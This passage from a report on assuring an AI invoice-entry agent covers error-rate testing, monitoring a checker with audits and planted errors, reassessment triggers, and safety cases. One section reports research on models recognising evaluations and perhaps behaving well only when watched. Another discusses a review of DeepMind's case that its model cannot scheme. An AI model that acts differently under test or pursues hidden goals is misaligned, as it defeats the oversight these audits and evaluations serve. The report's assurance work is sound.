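Tuning on the test set has a similar effect to extending the test after an error. If the company tries 20 prompts, each with a true error rate exactly at the limit, and tests each on its own 598 invoices, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes by luck. Fixing the errors and rerunning the same invoices is no better, because the agent may now get those invoices right without having improved on others. Littlewood and Strigini add that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that only a long period of use can show that it hasn't. After any change, the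 company needs a new sample for the final test.

A change in the mix of tasks can also invalidate the result. In a random sample of 598 invoices, a type that makes up 5% of invoices appears about 30 times. If the system makes no errors on those 30, the test shows only that its error rate for that type is below 9.5%. This hardly matters while the type stays rare, but if the company bought a business that mostly received such invoices, the overall error rate could exceed the limit established by the test.

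A new model version has different errors, so the count of error-free trials starts again. Salako and Muhammad likewise limit their 2026 results to the period between significant software updates, unless the assessor uses a more general model that accounts for the change. If the invoice company changes models every six months, it processes 60,000 invoices with each model. Even if all 60,000 were right, they would show only that the error rate was below one in 20,000.

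Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models questions about where each of 746 recorded interactions came from; 413 were from evaluations and 333 from real use. The models' answers separated the two groups with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. Within each of the three closed model families, the newest model scored highest.

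This shows that models can often recognise a test when someone asks them to, not that they do so unprompted or act on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Li and colleagues note that a model that recognises a test might behave well because someone is watching, or carelessly because nothing real is at stake.

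Unlike most evaluators, the invoice company can draw its sample from invoices the agent has already processed in normal work, so the agent has no test to recognise. Planted forgeries are harder to disguise as normal work. An invented supplier called "Test GmbH" with a round invoice total could reveal the test, so the tester should model the forgeries on real forged letters and send them in with the ordinary post.

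## Monitoring the mechanism in use and writing the case for adequacy

The company can test its agent thoroughly and still exceed its limit later, because suppliers, software and models keep changing. The log of entries the checker rejected is the easiest record to watch, but it can't show how many errors the checker accepted.

In the invented month, the checker rejected 466 entries, of which 370 were wrong. Suppose that some months later it rejects only 300, and clerks find that 204 of them were wrong. Either of these situations would produce the same log:

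| | The agent improved | The checker got weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entries | 220 | 400 |
| Wrong entries rejected | 204 | 204 |
| Right entries rejected | 96 | 96 |
| Wrong entries accepted | 16 | 196 |

If the checker got weaker, it now accepts almost four times as many wrong invoices as the company can tolerate. A rise in caught errors is just as ambiguous, because the agent may be making more mistakes or the checker may be catching a larger share of them.

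### Auditing accepted entries

The remedy is to audit a random sample of accepted entries every month. A program outside the agent's control should draw the sample, and a clerk should work out the correct entries independently, as in the original test. If the clerk finishes before the payment run, the company can still fix any errors found.

Suppose a clerk audits 600 released invoices a month, and the company investigates whenever six or more are wrong:

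| True error rate | Errors expected in 600 | Chance of finding six or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 2.3 | 3% |
| 0.5% | 3 | 8% |
| 1.0% | 6 | 56% |
| 2.0% | 12 | 98% |

The audit will almost certainly detect a jump to 2% within a month. It has only a slightly better than even chance of detecting a rise to 1%, and will usually miss a rise from 0.38% to just above the limit.

It also gives only a rough estimate of how many errors got through. If the clerk finds four errors in 600 of the 9,500 released invoices, the best estimate is 63 missed errors, but the true number could plausibly be between 17 and 160. Even if the clerk finds no errors in a month, that shows only that the rate is probably below 0.5%. Combining several months narrows the range, as long as nothing important has changed. At a true rate of 0.38%, the company would need about 16 months of audits for an even chance of showing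 that it meets the limit.

If the checker accepts one forged change of bank details in a month, the sample has only about a 6% chance of including it.

### Planted errors and rates over time

Planted errors can give a faster warning. The company might mix 40 wrong entries into each month's live work. If the checker catches 92.5% of them, as it did with real errors in the invented month, it will miss about three. If it has weakened as much as the table of rejected entries shows, it will miss about 20, and the company will know that the fall in rejections doesn't mean there are fewer errors.

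Since planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, the company should use this rate only to spot changes. An ordinary program must also keep planted entries out of the ledger and the payment run. Otherwise, the company could pay a supplier that doesn't exist.

The company should also track the correction, corruption and escalation rates each month, separately for printed and handwritten invoices. It needs the audit results as well as the log to calculate the correction rate, because the denominator includes the errors that the checker accepted.

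If the agent revises its entries, the company can measure corruption more efficiently by sampling only the entries that revision changed. In the invented month, revision changed about 330 entries and spoiled 24 of them. A sample of 100 changed entries would contain about seven spoiled ones, while a random sample of 600 from the whole month would contain one or two.

The company can count escalations every day, so it doesn't need to estimate the escalation rate from a sample. A fall in the rate is ambiguous for the same reason as a fall in rejections. The main risk of a rise is that the clerk's work gets worse. At 600 escalations a month, the clerk needs ten hours more than the company has budgeted and may start to rush.

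### Events that void the assessment

Some changes make the old test results unreliable as soon as they happen, so the company should decide in advance how to respond:

| Event | Why the old results may not hold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New model for the agent or checker | It makes different errors, which may be harder to notice | Suspend the change and keep the old version until the new one passes a full test |
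| New prompt | Correction and corruption rates can shift | Partial retest on a new sample before use |
| New or changed tool | It may fail silently, or retries may repeat an action | Suspend the actions that use it until it passes fault-injection tests |
| New supplier or layout | The test sample didn't contain its errors | Tighter escalation, with a clerk checking the first 60 invoices |
| Longer task | Early errors can cause later ones | Suspend the longer task until the agent passes a test at full length |
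| Six errors in an audit, or a sharp fall in planted errors caught | The error rate may exceed the limit | Tighter escalation while the company looks for the cause |
| Payment to a thief's account | The company tolerates only one in ten years | Suspend all automatic payments |

If a clerk finds no errors in a new supplier's first 60 invoices, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate for that supplier is below 5%. That bound is weak but acceptable for a supplier that sends only a few invoices a month.

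A provider may update a model without changing its name. The company should ask for a fixed version and rerun a small set of stored invoices every day to detect unannounced changes.

### The limits of human review

Auditing 600 invoices at six minutes each takes 60 hours a month, more than the 50 hours the company budgeted for escalations. The two together still take much less time than the 1,000 hours needed to enter all 10,000 invoices by hand.

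A clerk could work faster by comparing the agent's finished entry with the scan, but people tend to accept work that looks complete and plausible, and they often miss omissions, as Park and colleagues found. Suppose each comparison takes two minutes and the clerk overlooks 40% of the errors (both figures are invented). The audit then takes only 20 hours, but a clerk who finds three errors has probably missed another two.

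People also find it harder to stay attentive when errors are rare. Most entries the checks escalate are wrong, but an audit of 600 released invoices may contain only two or three errors. The company could add 12 known errors to the audit, so that the clerk meets an error about every 40 invoices. It could then also measure how many of the known errors the clerk catches.

### What an assurance case contains

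The company now has test results, audit results and a list of things that could go wrong. An assurance case is a document that connects them. It states a claim, the evidence for it, the assumptions that link the two, and the doubts that would defeat the claim (defeaters). If the claim is about safety, the document is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

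Critics argue that people who write such a case look for evidence that supports the conclusion they want. Their best-known example is the Nimrod, a British aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Haddon-Cave's accident report, which called the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it missed the key dangers. According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the report described a "culture of paper safety" at the expense of real safety. Hobbs's *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015) cites research suggesting that producing a safety case without this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible.

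Defenders of safety cases accept much of this criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes searching for defeaters, or doubts about the argument, throughout development and writing a counter-case, which argues that the main claim is false. It also recommends outside reviewers, but notes that they usually arrive late. *Defeater Cards* (2026) adds that authors should record their reasons and assumptions for each doubt, especially when they dismiss it, so that someone can reconsider it if circumstances change.

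Outside reviewers can find gaps in a safety case. Google DeepMind published one arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, partly because doing so would require the stealth of the most skilled humans. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) responds with two accidents that involved no stealth. A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The reviewers also point out that DeepMind doesn't explain how long the case remains valid or what behaviour would invalidate it.

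The review took six people about four person-months in total. It is good evidence that outsiders can find weaknesses the authors left in the argument, but a single review can't show whether safety cases lead to better decisions. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) finds reports of engineers using defeaters (recorded doubts about an argument) on real systems, but also disagreement about how much confidence a resolved doubt should add.

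The critics are right about the risk of bias, but an unwritten decision carries the same risk and gives a reviewer less to examine. The invoice company could ask someone affected by the agent's errors, such as the stock manager, to write the case against the agent before anyone approves it.

### What regulators and developers ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in the safety components of certain products, to be appropriately accurate and robust and to perform consistently throughout their life. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how these systems perform after release.

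Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved its start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems in use before these dates will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

Digital Policy Alert lists the monitoring duties in Article 72 as in force since 2 August 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Omnibus left the Act's general application date unchanged. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were postponed, so Article 72 probably has little practical effect before December 2027. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

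Neither article sets an error rate or specific requirements for self-correction, and an agent that enters invoices is unlikely to count as high-risk. The Omnibus comes closer to a test of adequacy in a recital on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent. Under that recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of such images, but it gives no number for "sufficiently".

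AI developers have begun to ask for safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines recommend tamper-proof records of what agents do, live monitoring with high recall (catching a large share of misaligned actions), and an alert system that can pause a run automatically. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, adds that several senior managers should review each case and that any of them should be able to veto the run.

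OpenAI has since put part of this into practice. According to Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026), the company requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development.

These measures are more specific about monitoring than the EU rules. However, the September guidelines cover only training, not deployment, and they deal with misaligned actions rather than ordinary mistakes such as a misread quantity. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following them all would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count an attempted misaligned action as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it.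 The invoice company could likewise keep counting the errors that the checker catches, since they show how much depends on the checker.

### The case for the invoice agent

The company has two designs to consider. It rejects the one in which the agent revises its own entries, because 1.0% of invoices were still wrong in the audit. In the other design, three checks examine each entry, and a clerk handles every entry that any of them rejects. The case for it might look like this:

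| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent, its three checks and the clerk together leave at most 50 of 10,000 invoices wrong a month, with at most 500 escalations |
| Evidence | One check accepts 30% of the agent's own errors, and repeated checks have a correlation of about 0.3, both measured on 80 errors. The clerk makes mistakes on 2% of escalated invoices |
| Assumptions | The 80 errors are typical, the third check follows the predicted curve, the checks don't reject too many right entries, and the unaided error rate stays at 4% |
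| Expected result | 38 errors missed by the checks (0.38%) and 10 mistakes by the clerk, or 48 in total |
| Main doubts | The blind spot may be larger than expected, or the checks' errors more strongly correlated |

The case against adequacy is strong. Nobody has tested the complete design, and the expected result is only two invoices below the limit. If that estimate were exactly right, the company would need roughly 300,000 trials for an even chance of proving that the total meets the limit. If either of the main doubts turned out to be right, the result would exceed the limit.

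The company can reduce its dependence on these uncertain figures by sending all 500 handwritten invoices straight to a clerk. In the earlier audit, handwritten invoices accounted for half of the agent's initial errors. The table shows the expected number of wrong invoices a month, if the checks perform as well on printed invoices as they do on average:

| | Agent handles all invoices | Agent handles only printed invoices |
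|---|---|---|
| Expected result | 48 | 35 |
| Blind spot contains 11% of errors | 59 | 41 |
| Correlation between checks is 0.5 | 69 | 46 |

The restricted version stays within the limit in all three cases, but it sends about 815 invoices a month to clerks, which takes 82 hours instead of 50 and exceeds the separate limit on escalations. With the audit, human review would take about 142 hours a month, still far less than entering everything by hand.

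The company therefore shouldn't let the agent handle all invoices yet. It can approve the restricted version for six months if it accepts the higher limit on escalations, under these conditions:

1. The hold on payments to recently changed bank accounts applies to every invoice.
2. A clerk audits 600 released invoices a month, and the company adds planted errors to the live work.
3. Any event in the table of reassessment triggers leads to the response listed there.
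4. Someone outside the project reviews the case and can stop the agent.
5. Approval ends after six months unless the company renews it on the basis of the audit results.

If the restricted version performs as expected, about 3,200 audited invoices would give an even chance of showing that it meets the limit. At 600 audits a month, that would take between five and six months. If the results are still inconclusive, the company can extend the trial under the same conditions. It should let the agent handle handwritten invoices only after testing all three checks on a much larger set of the agent's errors on such invoices.
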